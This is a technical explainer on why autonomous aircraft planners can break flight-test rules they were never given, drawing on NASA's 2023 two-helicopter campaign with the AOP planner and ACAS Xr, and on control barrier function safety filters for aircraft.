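# When an Autonomous Aircraft's Planner Breaks a Test Procedure It Was Never Given

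## What a planner knows and what a test procedure asks of it

An autonomy planner is software that chooses an aircraft's path or manoeuvre by searching for one that meets a set of goals and constraints. The goals typically include a destination and an arrival time, and the constraints typically include minimum distances from terrain, closed airspace and other aircraft. Research agencies, armed forces and manufacturers test such planners on real aircraft, usually with a pilot on board who can take over, and often with a second aircraft close by.

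Suppose two aircraft fly side by side, about a thousand feet apart, with a planner controlling the one on the left. The test team has briefed both crews that neither aircraft may turn toward the other. Nobody has given the planner that rule or configured it to avoid the other aircraft. Partway through the run, the best route to the next waypoint begins with a right turn, and the aircraft starts to turn. The pilot on board disconnects the software and levels the wings.

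A planner can turn toward a neighbouring aircraft without malfunctioning. This one found the best route under the constraints it had, and the rule it broke existed only on a sheet of paper in the cockpit. If the engineers reran the search on the ground, they would get the same turn. A bug or bad position data can also cause such a turn, and the two cases look identical from the other cockpit. But a bug has to be repaired, while a missing rule requires either a new constraint in the software or people who make up for its absence.

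### The software, the aircraft and the people

A NASA test campaign that ended in October 2023 had most of the elements of this situation. *Integration of Automated Systems Test Campaign NC-IAS* (Baccheschi, Eng and colleagues, 2024) describes how two Sikorsky helicopters deliberately flew at each other off the coast of Connecticut. The ownship, a modified S-76B, carried the software under test. The intruder, a Black Hawk, was there to create a conflict for the software to resolve.

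Two programs alternated in resolving conflicts. NASA's Autonomous Operations Planner planned several minutes ahead and offered the pilot new routes. ACAS-Xr, a collision avoidance system for rotorcraft, handled closer conflicts and issued resolution advisories, which are commands to make a specific manoeuvre. Both programs sent their path or manoeuvre to the Sikorsky software that flew the helicopter, which was in effect an autopilot.

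Sikorsky had built that lower layer to the strictest standard for safety-critical code, while NASA wrote its research software to a much looser one. The arrangement worked because the Sikorsky layer would disengage the research software whenever a command reached one of its design limits. This protects well against breaking the helicopter but poorly against an ordinary turn in the wrong direction. The team had agreed on a turn rate of 3 degrees per second for the research software, which is a gentle standard-rate turn and would not strain the helicopter even if it were toward another aircraft.

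A safety pilot, who monitors the autonomy and can take control at any time, sat in the left seat of each helicopter. A NASA research pilot ran the experiment from the right seat. A test conductor and a group of engineers followed both aircraft from a ground control station, a large trailer with radios, telemetry and displays of the distance between the two helicopters.

The software could avoid only what was in its data, whether or not it was really there. The NASA team gave the planner between 250 and 330 virtual aircraft, simulated Dallas–Fort Worth traffic moved to Connecticut, and the planner had to route around them as if they were real. To demonstrate a ground-avoidance program, the crew flew the S-76B at a 3,000-foot wall that existed only in software. A test team ought to worry more about a real aircraft that is missing from the data, because the software will leave it no room.

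### Why a second aircraft is there

Flying close to another aircraft is the most dangerous part of such a test, so there has to be a reason for it. An intruder has to come close because avoidance software does nothing until something is near. The NASA team planned many of its runs so that the two helicopters, if neither manoeuvred, would pass a tenth or a fifth of a nautical mile apart (roughly 600 or 1,200 feet) at their closest point of approach. The magazine Aerospace America reported that the researchers were looking for weaknesses that simulations had not uncovered.

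Flying in formation requires aircraft to stay close to each other. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) analyzes the hazards of using a neural network to fly a wingman's aircraft. The system it considers has a lead aircraft, a wingman and a monitor that intervenes to prevent the two aircraft from colliding.

*Chase Aircraft and Helicopter Usage Criteria During RDT&E*, a procedure for contractors who test aircraft, defines a chase aircraft as one that accompanies hazardous test flights so that its crew can watch the test aircraft for safety and use what they see to help its pilot. This role does not involve the software.

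The planner has to be configured differently for each of these roles. The intruder is nearly always in the planner's data, since avoiding it is the point of the run. The formation partner has to be there too, but with a small minimum separation, because a planner set to keep 4,000 feet from everything would break up the formation. The chase aircraft is easy to leave out because it flies for the benefit of the people involved, who can see it.

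### Test points, test cards and mission rules

*Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification* (Costello, Jewell and Xu, 2020) describes how the US Navy divides testing. Developmental testing checks a system against the written requirements in its contract, using mostly objective criteria such as reaching 300 knots in level flight at 10,000 feet. Operational testing then assesses whether the system suits its mission under realistic conditions, which the test team normally decides by opinion. The US Defense Department has a separate handbook for autonomy, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, 2025).

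Tests are divided into test points, each a single condition at which the team needs data. A test card sets out how to fly a test point. In the NASA campaign, each card for the planner described one encounter or one change to the ownship's arrival time. The cards also had to include the behaviour the team expected from the software and the manoeuvre the crews would use to separate if the run ended early. The crews completed 34 of the 51 cards for the planner.

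Mission rules sit above the cards and apply to every run. Baccheschi and colleagues list rules on daylight, weather, lightning and radio contact, and a rule that every card must first have gone through a simulator. Other rules concern the second aircraft. For example, at least one pilot had to have the other helicopter in sight by the time the two were three-quarters of a nautical mile apart, unless they were separated by at least 500 feet in height. It is hard to see how anyone would put that rule into a planner, because it depends on what a pilot can see.

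### Three limits that are easy to confuse

The aircraft's physical limits are what its structure, engines and rotors can bear, and the manufacturer publishes them. The configured envelope is the set of hazards, limits and distances that engineers have given the planner. The test procedure is the set of rules the team must follow in flight, whether or not the software has them. People call all three "the limits", so a team can wrongly assume that a planner that stays within the limits it was given will also follow the procedure.

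The configured envelope often lies well inside the aircraft's physical limits. Costello and colleagues examined a UH-1 helicopter whose software picked its own landing sites. The slope limits in the controller were stricter than the helicopter's own, so the software would reject some ground where the helicopter could have landed safely.

The configured envelope and the test procedure don't nest this way, because different people write them for different purposes. ACAS-Xr guarded a zone of 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically around the aircraft in its collision avoidance mode, and 4,000 and 450 feet in its broader detect-and-avoid mode. For the planner, the research team chose 1,500 and 450 feet. Under NASA's mission rules, a run ended if the helicopters came within a quarter of a nautical mile (about 1,500 feet) horizontally and 250 feet vertically. A manoeuvre that carries the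 ownship past the intruder at the same height and 1,000 feet to one side is well within the airframe's limits and succeeds by the collision avoidance setting, but it breaches the mission rules.

Something close to this happened in October 2023. Late in one encounter, ACAS-Xr had already begun its avoiding manoeuvre when the crews ended the run with a knock-it-off, the radio call that stops a test at once and starts a rehearsed separation. Baccheschi and colleagues judged that the automatic manoeuvre would have prevented a collision but might not have given the separation required by the mission rules. They left open whether the software had done what its designers wanted or had limited the manoeuvre too much, and the outcome alone doesn't settle which. The encounter is therefore not a clear example of software that works as designed and still breaks a rule. Baccheschi, the project's chief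 engineer, also told Aerospace America that no software breakdown had required a pilot to intervene, which is consistent with this account if breaking a test rule doesn't count as a breakdown.

Enforcing the configured envelope more strictly also does not stop a planner from breaking a test procedure it was never given. Run-time assurance uses a monitor that overrides an untrusted controller before it breaks a stated limit. On the X-62, a modified F-16, human pilots tried to push such a monitor past its limits on position, altitude and g-load, and according to Aerospace America they could not. But a turn toward a wingman can stay within all three limits even if the test procedure forbids it.

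### Known limits

A known limit is a gap that a team has found, written down and briefed to the crews, but not removed from the software. The NASA campaign had a well-documented one, though it concerned ride quality and not traffic. On the first research flights, in August 2022, the helicopter began to pitch up and down. The team later described the motion as a swing of 5 or 6 degrees either way, about once every five seconds. It happened because NASA's software had to bring the aircraft to a point within seconds of a set time, so it kept adjusting the ground speed for the wind, and a helicopter changes speed by tilting its nose.

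The team documented the problem and added a speed controller, which reduced the oscillation but didn't eliminate it. They then listed the oscillation as a hazard, rated occasional and of negligible severity. A mission rule required the aircrew and the control room to watch for it, and the safety pilot decided when it had gone too far. Crews flew runs near the hover by hand, partly to limit the oscillation.

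Baccheschi and colleagues say they stopped there because tuning the controller for every phase of flight and a wide range of winds would have taken multiple flight hours, and the campaign was about avoidance software. The two helicopters flew a combined 71.7 hours in the campaign. More generally, changing software in the middle of a test series can introduce new behaviour and makes earlier runs harder to compare with later ones. The team went into its last phase with five open discrepancy reports, none of them safety-critical.

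So accepting a known limit can be sensible, but people must then remember to allow for it while they are busy. The acceptance also holds only for that test, with those crews and a safety pilot on board. If the software later goes into service, it will still have the limit, but its users won't have the test card. Baccheschi and colleagues say of their own case that anyone who wants to use such tightly timed routes operationally will have to spend the time on tuning that they did not.

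### What the different kinds of evidence can support

Theory in this field mostly means proofs about a mathematical model of the aircraft. A proof can establish that an aircraft that starts in a safe state will stay in one, provided the model is right. It covers infinitely many cases, which no flight programme can do, but it applies only to the bound that somebody specified. Costello and colleagues note that NASA's work of this kind addresses objective standards, such as keeping 1,000 feet of separation, and not tasks that require judgement.

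People look for limits that nobody wrote down by analyzing the system before flight, when a missing rule takes the least effort to find. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* works from possible accidents to hazards and then to the constraints that would prevent them. The method does not estimate how often anything will happen, and its results depend on what the analysts think of.

Simulation gives numbers and is easy to repeat across hundreds of wind conditions, but it contains only what its builders put in. Engineers could reproduce the NASA oscillation in Sikorsky's simulator, but only the first flights with both helicopters, in June 2023, revealed that the intruder's broadcast position sometimes lagged or dropped out for 10 to 45 seconds.

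Flight tests use real radios, winds and crews, and one flight is enough to prove that a gap exists, but they are weak evidence that there are no gaps. The final NASA phase produced 67 encounters and planner runs. Even if 67 independent trials all succeeded, the true failure rate could still be a little over 4 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. These runs were also scripted, most of them against a single intruder, and were not a random sample of traffic.

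Records of deployed systems come from far more hours and include situations that no one scripted. But they contain only what somebody noticed and logged, for software in the configuration its operator used. In AIN's *Reliable Completes Detect and avoid Tests Near Airports* (2026), the company Reliable reports that ACAS X, the family to which ACAS-Xr belongs, behaves differently near airports than en route. A clean record from cruising flight is therefore weak evidence about how the same software behaves in an airport's traffic pattern.

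## Why a planner turns toward an aircraft it was not told to avoid

### The planner as an optimiser

Engineers usually set up path planning as an optimisation problem. The planner computes a cost for each possible path, such as flight time or battery charge, and searches for the cheapest path that meets every constraint on a list. Let $p(t)$ be the ownship's position at time $t$ along a path $p$, $J(p)$ the cost of that path, $q_i(t)$ the predicted position of aircraft $i$, and $D_i$ the minimum separation from it. The planner has to solve

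$$\min_p J(p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |p(t) - q_i(t)| \ge D_i \ \text{ for all } t \text{ and all } i \text{ in } L,$$

where $L$ is the list of aircraft it has to avoid. Real planners use separate horizontal and vertical distances and have further constraints for terrain, airspace and performance, but these don't affect the argument.

If aircraft $k$ is flying alongside but isn't in $L$, its position $q_k(t)$ appears nowhere in the problem. Moving it from five miles away to 500 feet off the wing changes neither the cost of any path nor the set of paths that meet the constraints, so the lowest-cost path stays the same. Aircraft $k$ can affect the plan only indirectly, if a listed aircraft swerves to avoid it, since the planner may respond to the swerve. In a test with two aircraft, there is usually no other aircraft to do this.

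The planner doesn't tend to turn either toward or away from aircraft $k$. The direction of a turn depends on the next waypoint, the wind and the listed hazards. A team could fly a dozen runs without trouble and conclude that the planner was avoiding aircraft $k$, when the waypoints just happened to be on the other side.

If a listed aircraft is in the way, the optimal path will often pass it at exactly the distance $D_i$, because leaving more room takes more time or energy. A human pilot told to stay 1,500 feet away would probably leave some extra margin, but a planner leaves only the margin built into $D_i$ or the predicted positions.

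Engineers can also add a penalty to the planner's cost function that grows as the distance to another aircraft shrinks, which lets the planner trade distance for time. If passing at 1,000 feet carries the same penalty as ten seconds of flying, the planner will pass at that distance to save fifteen seconds. A hard constraint rules out such trades, but it may leave no acceptable path, so the designers must decide in advance which constraint to relax.

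### A turn from half a mile away

In this example, two aircraft fly level at 100 knots, side by side and 0.5 nautical miles apart, with the neighbouring aircraft on the ownship's right. At time zero the ownship begins a 90-degree right turn at 3 degrees per second, while the neighbour flies straight on. The example ignores the brief time the ownship needs to bank, and any steady wind, because it carries both aircraft along equally.

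At 100 knots an aircraft covers $V = 0.0278$ nautical miles per second. The turn rate is $\omega = 0.0524$ radians per second, so the radius of the turn is $R = V/\omega = 0.53$ nautical miles. After turning through an angle $\theta = \omega t$, the ownship has moved $R(1-\cos\theta)$ to the right and $R\sin\theta$ forward. The neighbouring aircraft has moved $Vt = R\theta$ forward. The separation in nautical miles is therefore

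$$d(t) = \sqrt{\left[0.5 - R(1-\cos\theta)\right]^2 + \left[R(\theta - \sin\theta)\right]^2}.$$

The first bracket is the sideways gap, and the second is how far the ownship has fallen behind.

| Time (s) | Angle turned | Sideways gap (NM) | Distance behind (NM) | Separation (NM) | Separation (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 3,040 |
| 10 | 30° | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 2,610 |
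| 15 | 45° | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 2,110 |
| 20 | 60° | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1,540 |
| 24 | 72° | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 1,280 |
| 30 | 90° | −0.03 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1,850 |

The separation falls below a quarter of a mile just after 20 seconds, reaches its minimum of about 0.21 miles after about 24 seconds, and is back above a quarter of a mile by 28 seconds. The ownship crosses behind the neighbouring aircraft without a collision, but the two spend about eight seconds inside the quarter-mile limit of NASA's mission rules.

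The aircraft lose separation slowly at first, about 430 feet in the first ten seconds and about 1,070 in the next ten, so a crew that waits to see whether the turn will continue uses up much of its time while little seems to be happening. The crew has much less time if the aircraft start closer together. From 1,000 feet apart, the same turn would bring them within 500 feet of each other after about 11 seconds and within about 255 feet after 15.

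With a gentler turn of 1.5 degrees per second, the aircraft would pass about 940 feet apart instead of 1,275, because the ownship keeps more of its forward speed as it moves across and so passes closer behind the other aircraft. A turn-rate limit that is easier on the helicopter can therefore make this encounter worse.

### NASA's Autonomous Operations Planner

NASA began developing the Autonomous Operations Planner (AOP) for airliners in the late 1990s and later adapted it for air taxis. *Flight Evaluation of In-Flight Strategic Path Planning Automation for Future High-Density Operations* (Barrows, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that flew in the 2023 campaign. Each copy of AOP plans for a single aircraft. It works with four-dimensional trajectories, which give a latitude, longitude and altitude for each future moment.

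AOP starts from the trajectories of other aircraft. Its design assumes that every aircraft shares its flight intent, meaning its whole planned trajectory, and announces any change at once. According to *Designing a Flight Test of a Flight Path Management System for Advanced Air Mobility Research*, by Nelson, Ballin and colleagues, NASA's connecting software, or middleware, gave AOP the current state and intent of the intruder and the virtual aircraft during the campaign. Those aircraft made up the list $L$.

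A conflict detector then runs all the trajectories forward. Karr, Sturdy and colleagues report in *An Experimental System for Strategic Flight Path Management in Advanced Air Mobility* that it checked every 3 seconds whether its own aircraft would come within 1,500 feet horizontally and 450 feet vertically of another aircraft, or enter restricted airspace. It normally alerted the crew once the predicted loss of separation was three minutes away; the airline version had used ten minutes. Barrows and colleagues say they assumed these separation distances would suit future air-taxi traffic but had not validated them.

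The detector also allows for aircraft that don't follow their plans exactly. In 2023 it assumed each could be up to 150 feet to either side of its path, 25 feet above or below, and 3 seconds early or late. It tested the worst case within those limits. Three seconds at 100 knots is about 500 feet, so these allowances add substantial margin, but only around aircraft on the list.

Right-of-way rules decide which aircraft has to move. In some simulated encounters they gave the ownship priority, so AOP waited for the intruder to resolve the conflict. Because the intruder had no AOP, the conflict went unresolved until the priority switched. Nelson and colleagues report that the team configured all other aircraft as "unequipped", which made the ownship give way every time. Without that setting, AOP could predict a conflict with an aircraft on its list and still wait a while before changing the path.

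When the ownship has to move, AOP searches for a new path with a genetic algorithm, which scores a set of candidates, keeps the better ones and varies them to produce the next set. The candidates come from fixed manoeuvre patterns, such as flying parallel to the old route or lengthening it, and fall into four groups that change the route, the altitude, both, or only the speed. The algorithm ran 20 generations of 20 candidates for each group, up to 1,600 in all. The team set it to favour paths that would use the least battery charge in an electric aircraft.

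Every candidate goes back through the conflict detector, which rejects any that fails to solve the problem or creates a new conflict within the next six minutes. If no candidate can both avoid the traffic and arrive on time, AOP is designed to give up the arrival time. The research pilot then picks from up to four options.

If AOP had held the neighbouring aircraft's trajectory in the side-by-side example, it would have rejected the turn, because 1,275 feet at the same altitude is less than 1,500. Turning later would not have worked, because the two aircraft would still have been side by side. Slowing down first to let the neighbouring aircraft draw ahead could have worked, as could climbing far enough.

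AOP also cannot resolve a conflict less than 40 seconds away, because the first 40 seconds of any new path must match the old one to give the pilot time to choose before the manoeuvre starts. In the side-by-side turn, the aircraft reach their closest point in 24 seconds. If the neighbouring aircraft entered AOP's data only as the turn began, AOP could not offer a useful path. Earlier versions had a tactical layer for such cases, but the team switched it off to test the strategic part alone.

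A planner can fail to avoid even an aircraft on the list. When an aircraft received a new arrival time, AOP first proposed a speed change without checking it for conflicts, because NASA had not yet built that check. Karr and colleagues report that this sometimes put the ownship into conflict with the intruder as soon as the pilot accepted the change. The team knew about the defect before the flights and had pilots wait for a further advisory to resolve the conflict.

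AOP's conflict detection was also unstable when aircraft flew parallel courses. AOP recalculated both trajectories before each check, and when one aircraft slowly overtook the other, small changes could move the result back and forth across the threshold, which made the predicted conflict appear and disappear in simulation.

The constraint also applies only to the path that AOP predicts for its own aircraft. In early simulations, another program wrote the ownship's flight plan, while AOP checked its own prediction of the flight. AOP predicted a slower descent than the other program did, and therefore a faster cruise to arrive on time. In AOP's prediction, the ownship passed safely ahead of an intruder, but the simulated aircraft flew the other program's plan and lost separation. AOP had declared the plan free of conflicts even though the intruder was on the list with the right distance. The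 team solved this by having AOP generate every flight plan.

### The ACAS X family

ACAS X is a family of collision avoidance systems with variants for different types of aircraft. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and MIT Lincoln Laboratory designed the rotorcraft variant, ACAS Xr, for the US Federal Aviation Administration, according to Aerospace America.

The logic in TCAS II, the predecessor of ACAS X, first chooses between a climb and a descent and then takes the least disruptive rate that meets its thresholds, according to an expert quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation. ACAS X does most of its optimisation before flight. Its designers assign penalties to outcomes such as collisions and unnecessary alerts, compute the best action for a very large number of encounter states, and store the results in a table. In the air, the software estimates the current state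 and looks up the stored action.

ACAS X works from surveillance tracks, which are estimates of another aircraft's position and velocity, so it doesn't need that aircraft's intended route. Rorie and Smith (2024), in *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr*, list the possible sources: position broadcasts (ADS-B), active surveillance, onboard radar and ground-based surveillance. ACAS X cannot avoid an aircraft that none of these sources detects, because it has no track for it.

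The equipment on board therefore matters as much as the settings. The Air Current reports that ACAS X requires a receiver for ADS-B broadcasts. It also reports that US accident investigators found ACAS X would have given the pilots of a Black Hawk a traffic alert 73 seconds before their January 2025 collision with a regional jet.

In its collision avoidance configuration, ACAS Xr first gives a traffic advisory, which helps the pilot find the other aircraft but suggests no manoeuvre. If the threat grows, it issues a resolution advisory that commands a direction of flight, a vertical speed or both. Pilots should respond within five seconds. The detect-and-avoid configuration, designed mainly for remote pilots, adds earlier cautions and shows which directions and vertical speeds to avoid.

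The detect-and-avoid configuration also depends on the other aircraft's assigned class. For an "en-route" aircraft, the software protects a zone of 4,000 feet horizontally and 450 feet vertically, with a time threshold of 35 seconds, measured roughly to the closest point of approach. For an aircraft in a "terminal" area, near an airport, the software reduces the horizontal distance to 1,500 feet and uses no time threshold. It also drops the cautions and commands no turns, because a large turn on final approach would disrupt controllers and other traffic. A class for dense "structured" airspace uses the same smaller zone but allows turns. When the helicopters flew, nobody had decided when this class should apply, and the test team set the classes by hand.

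In the side-by-side example the choice of class makes a large difference:

| System and setting | Aircraft it takes into account | Separation it protects | When the example breaches the horizontal distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOP, 2023 settings | Aircraft whose state and intent it receives | 1,500 ft and 450 ft | About 20 seconds into the turn |
| ACAS Xr, en-route | Tracked aircraft in the default class | 4,000 ft and 450 ft, plus the time threshold | Before the turn begins |
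| ACAS Xr, terminal or structured | Tracked aircraft that a user puts in this class | 1,500 ft and 450 ft | About 20 seconds into the turn |
| ACAS Xr, near mid-air collision | Any tracked aircraft | 500 ft and 100 ft | Never |

The software protects these distances, and its first alert would normally come earlier. In the en-route class the two aircraft are too close from the start, so a crew that wanted to fly side by side could expect alerts throughout the run. To avoid them, the crew might choose a smaller zone or remove the neighbouring aircraft from the list used in the calculation. Either choice makes sense for straight flight but weakens the protection against a turn.

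### Four kinds of gap

A planner that works as designed can break a test procedure for four different reasons, and the repair depends on which one applies.

The neighbouring aircraft may be missing from the planner's traffic data. In NASA's campaign, AOP's data covered the intruder and the virtual aircraft, but not outside aircraft such as a private aeroplane crossing Long Island Sound. Nelson and colleagues report that the team handled this with a mission rule, ending the run if an outside aircraft came within 3 nautical miles horizontally and 2,000 feet vertically, unless it was clearly no factor. To handle this in software, AOP would need a source for the outside aircraft's trajectory as well as a new line in a settings file.

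Sometimes the aircraft is on the list, but with a smaller separation than the procedure requires. If $D$ is 0.2 nautical miles in the side-by-side example, the planner accepts the turn because the aircraft never come closer than 0.21 nautical miles, but the turn breaks a 0.25-nautical-mile rule by about 245 feet. This mismatch is the easiest to fix because only a number has to change, but Karr and colleagues point out that large separations restrict how much traffic an area can hold. Small separations leave little room for mistakes, and pilots told Rorie and Smith that the reduced zones in ACAS Xr gave them no buffer for a slow or wrong first response.

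A rule about direction or sequence is harder, because no value of $D$ can express it. Suppose the two aircraft start 2 nautical miles apart instead of half a mile. The same right turn now brings them no closer than about 1.25 miles, five times AOP's minimum, but it still breaks a rule against turning toward the neighbouring aircraft. That rule is $\omega \sin\beta \le 0$, where $\beta$ is the bearing of the neighbouring aircraft, measured clockwise from the ownship's nose, and $\omega$ is the turn rate, positive to the right. The rule limits a command, as a control barrier function does, whereas AOP's traffic constraint only compares positions.

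Designers can build in such a rule if they foresee it, as with ACAS Xr's ban on commanded turns against terminal traffic. Rules that depend on the order of events are harder to handle. Under NASA's mission rules, the helicopters could be inside the separation standard only if the ownship had already begun a manoeuvre from AOP and the two were moving apart. Whether a position was allowed therefore depended on what had happened before it.

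Finally, the aircraft may be on the list with the right separation, but its data may arrive late. At 100 knots, a position report that is 10 seconds old is 0.28 nautical miles behind the real aircraft. If a planner treated that report as current and crossed 0.28 nautical miles ahead of the reported position, it would be aiming at the aircraft. In June 2023, the intruder's broadcasts sometimes lagged or dropped out for up to 45 seconds, in which time an aircraft at 100 knots flies 1.25 nautical miles.

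Software can project an old position report forward, and shared intent improves the projection. The error stays small while the neighbouring aircraft keeps to its plan, but grows when that aircraft manoeuvres, which is also when accuracy matters most. Longer data routes add more places where delay can occur. Reliable Robotics' *UAS BAA Call 005 Final Report* includes among its aims analysing how well ground surveillance tracks perform after they are sent to the aircraft over a data link.

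### Learned controllers

A learned controller usually has no list of aircraft that an engineer can read. Its behaviour comes from training, most often by reinforcement learning in simulation. The controller flies many simulated episodes and receives a numerical reward for what happens in them. The training algorithm adjusts the controller's neural network to increase the average total reward. Anything the simulator left out or the reward did not count could not affect that total.

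If the network's inputs don't include the neighbouring aircraft, then, as with the planner, the same inputs produce the same commands wherever that aircraft is. If the inputs include it but the reward doesn't account for it, and its movements provide no other useful information, a controller that ignores it can score as well as any other, so training doesn't favour avoidance.

The network's behaviour is less predictable if it has an input for a neighbouring aircraft but no such aircraft appeared in training. The input stayed at some placeholder value, so training never tested how the network responds to other values. On the first flight with a real aircraft alongside, the network won't have learned to avoid it, but the commands may still change in a way that nobody chose. A planner is easier to reason about here, because an aircraft that is not in its cost function or constraints provably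 has no effect.

A planner can still turn toward another aircraft even when its reward penalises the hazard. If the reward penalises only separations below 500 feet, the side-by-side turn incurs no penalty, since the aircraft stay 1,275 feet apart. Even a penalty at the right distance is usually one term in a sum, so the planner may learn to accept an occasional close pass to save time. And if all the training encounters were head-on or crossing, the results are little evidence of how the planner will behave near an aircraft that has been flying alongside for ten minutes.

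To find the gap, engineers have to check which aircraft the training simulator contained, where they were positioned, and what the reward penalised. Those records show what the controller could have learned, but only testing can establish whether it did. Repair usually means retraining, which can change behaviour the team has already tested. By contrast, adding a distant aircraft to a planner's list of aircraft to avoid doesn't change the path it chooses, provided that path already keeps the required distance.

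## Writing safe bounds as mathematics

Engineers can change the software that chooses the manoeuvre by adding an aircraft to a planner's list or retraining a network. They can also leave that software alone and have a program check each command just before it reaches the aircraft. The program can do this only if somebody has written "stay clear of that aircraft" as a calculation.

### The safe set and the barrier condition

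Let $x$ be the state, meaning the ownship's position, velocity and attitude, together with whatever the system knows about other aircraft. Engineers choose a function $h(x)$ that is positive while the aircraft keeps the bound with room to spare, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The safe set is then

$$C = \{x : h(x) \ge 0\}.$$

A controller keeps the bound if every flight that starts in $C$ stays in $C$. Since $h$ changes continuously, the aircraft can leave only by passing through $h = 0$, so in principle it would be enough to forbid $h$ from falling at that moment. In practice this is useless, because a rule that acts only at the edge demands an instant stop. A control barrier function avoids this by limiting how fast $h$ may fall everywhere in the safe set, with a limit that tightens as $h$ shrinks:

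$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha(h).$$

Here $\alpha$ is any continuous, increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The simplest choice is $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$ for some positive rate $\gamma$. To see why this works, look at how the product $h\,e^{\gamma t}$ changes:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(h\,e^{\gamma t}\right) = \left(\frac{dh}{dt} + \gamma h\right)e^{\gamma t} \ge 0.$$

The product never decreases, so $h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\gamma t}$. The margin can shrink toward zero, but it can't become negative.

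For example, suppose $\gamma$ is 0.1 per second and the software can set the closing speed directly. With 1,000 feet of margin left, the aircraft may close at up to 100 feet per second. The software leaves a planner's command to close at 60 unchanged and reduces a command to close at 150 to 100. With 300 feet left, the limit is 30 feet per second.

In general a filter picks the permitted command nearest to the one the planner or learned controller asked for. If $u_d$ is the desired command, the filter solves

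$$\min_u \|u - u_d\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt}(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

In the usual aircraft models, $dh/dt$ is linear in the command, which makes the problem easy enough to solve on paper. Let $a$ be the slack under the desired command, $dh/dt(x,u_d) + \alpha(h)$, and let $b$ be the vector that describes how strongly each part of the command changes $dh/dt$. If $a \ge 0$, the filter passes $u_d$ on. Otherwise it issues

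$$u = u_d - \frac{a}{\|b\|^2}\,b,$$

which is the smallest correction that just satisfies the condition. Real filters also weight the parts of the command, since a unit of roll rate and a unit of acceleration are not comparable.

All of this requires every safe state to have at least one acceptable command. The definition of a control barrier function includes this requirement, and it is easy to write down an $h$ that fails it.

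### From distance to roll rate

For separation from aircraft $i$, with the symbols used earlier for positions and minimum separation, the natural choice is

$$h_i = \|p - q_i(t)\| - D_i, \qquad \frac{dh_i}{dt} = n_i \cdot (v - v_i).$$

Here $v$ and $v_i$ are the velocities of the ownship and the other aircraft, and $n_i$ is the unit vector that points from the other aircraft to the ownship. The rate of change is minus the closing speed, so the filter needs the other aircraft's velocity as well as its position. With $D_i$ at 1,500 feet and $\gamma$ at 0.1, this condition would first limit the side-by-side turn after about 12 seconds, when the aircraft are about 2,450 feet apart.

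A geofence is a boundary in the air that the aircraft must not cross. If $p_f$ is a point on a flat fence, $n_f$ the unit vector that points to the permitted side and $D_f$ the distance to keep from it, then

$$h_f = n_f \cdot (p - p_f) - D_f, \qquad \frac{dh_f}{dt} = n_f \cdot v.$$

Neither rate of change contains anything the flight controls can set at once. They depend on velocity, while the software commands acceleration, pitch rate and roll rate. A common repair is to treat the barrier condition itself as the new quantity to keep positive:

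$$h_e = h + \frac{1}{\gamma}\frac{dh}{dt}.$$

If $h_e$ stays non-negative, then $dh/dt \ge -\gamma h$, which is the original condition. The rate of change of $h_e$ contains acceleration, which the filter can adjust. It still doesn't contain roll rate, because an aeroplane turns by rolling first. Roll rate changes the bank angle, the bank angle sets the turn rate, and only the turn rate changes the direction of the velocity.

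### Simulated collision avoidance and geofencing

The missing roll rate mattered in simulations by Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*. They modelled an aircraft with seven state variables (position, attitude and speed) and three commands (acceleration, roll rate and pitch rate). The ownship flew straight at about 314 knots. An intruder started 10,000 feet to its right, on course to hit it after 25 seconds.

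With the repaired function $h_e$, the filter avoided the intruder by making the ownship speed up and climb, without ever rolling. For a vertical geofence, the same design commanded the aircraft to slow down and stop in front of the fence. This was mathematically correct for the model, which had no minimum flying speed, but no aeroplane could stop in midair.

The second design used backstepping, which first calculates a safe turn rate, then subtracts from $h_e$ a penalty for the gap between that rate and the actual one. Because turn rate depends on bank angle, roll rate now appears in the derivative, and the filter can use it. In a scenario with the intruder and two fences, the ownship accelerated, pitched up and turned left to avoid the intruder, then turned right to stay inside the fences. It ended up flying parallel to a fence, with the filter still overriding the planned trajectory.

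A third design left the aircraft model out of the filter. It calculated a safe velocity and relied on the existing flight controller to follow it. This design also satisfied all three constraints, but it needed larger control inputs. Its proof assumes that the flight controller corrects velocity errors faster than the filter lets the margin shrink.

Molnar and colleagues handled several constraints at once by merging them into one function, a smooth approximation of the smallest $h_i$. The merged value never exceeds the true smallest margin, so any error is on the safe side. With their settings and three constraints, it can understate that margin by up to 157 metres.

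The last simulation used flight-test data to model the X-62, the modified F-16, in more detail. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning flew the aircraft and held its altitude, heading and speed. The aircraft was heading toward another one, and the backstepping filter changed the network's commands enough to avoid a collision. The filter did this without any retraining of the network or any information about how the network worked.

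It is thin evidence for anything broader, though. The simulation with the detailed model covered collision avoidance but not a fence, and Molnar and colleagues call the result a first step. In the simpler simulations, the intruder flew in a straight line and the filter had the intruder's exact position and velocity. The minimum separation in those simulations was set at 30 metres, or about 100 feet, so the ownship could pass that close to another aircraft and still be within the filter's safe bounds. NASA's mission rules required far more room.

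### When no acceptable command exists

Two constraints can each be reasonable and still conflict. Suppose a fence is to the ownship's left, with 300 feet of margin, and a neighbouring aircraft is to its right, with 200 feet of margin beyond the minimum separation. Again let $\gamma$ be 0.1 per second, and let the software set sideways speed directly. The fence condition allows the ownship to move left at no more than 30 feet per second. If the neighbour moves left at 60 feet per second, the separation condition requires the ownship to move left at 40 or more. No sideways speed satisfies both conditions, although the ownship has not yet broken either limit.

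Merging the two functions doesn't remove the conflict and can hide it. If the two margins happen to be equal, moving left increases one exactly as much as it reduces the other, so the vector $b$ is zero. The formula that Molnar and colleagues use then leaves the planner's command unchanged. Their theorem doesn't cover this case, because the merged function is no longer a control barrier function. They say that finding the conditions under which a merged function remains valid is an open problem.

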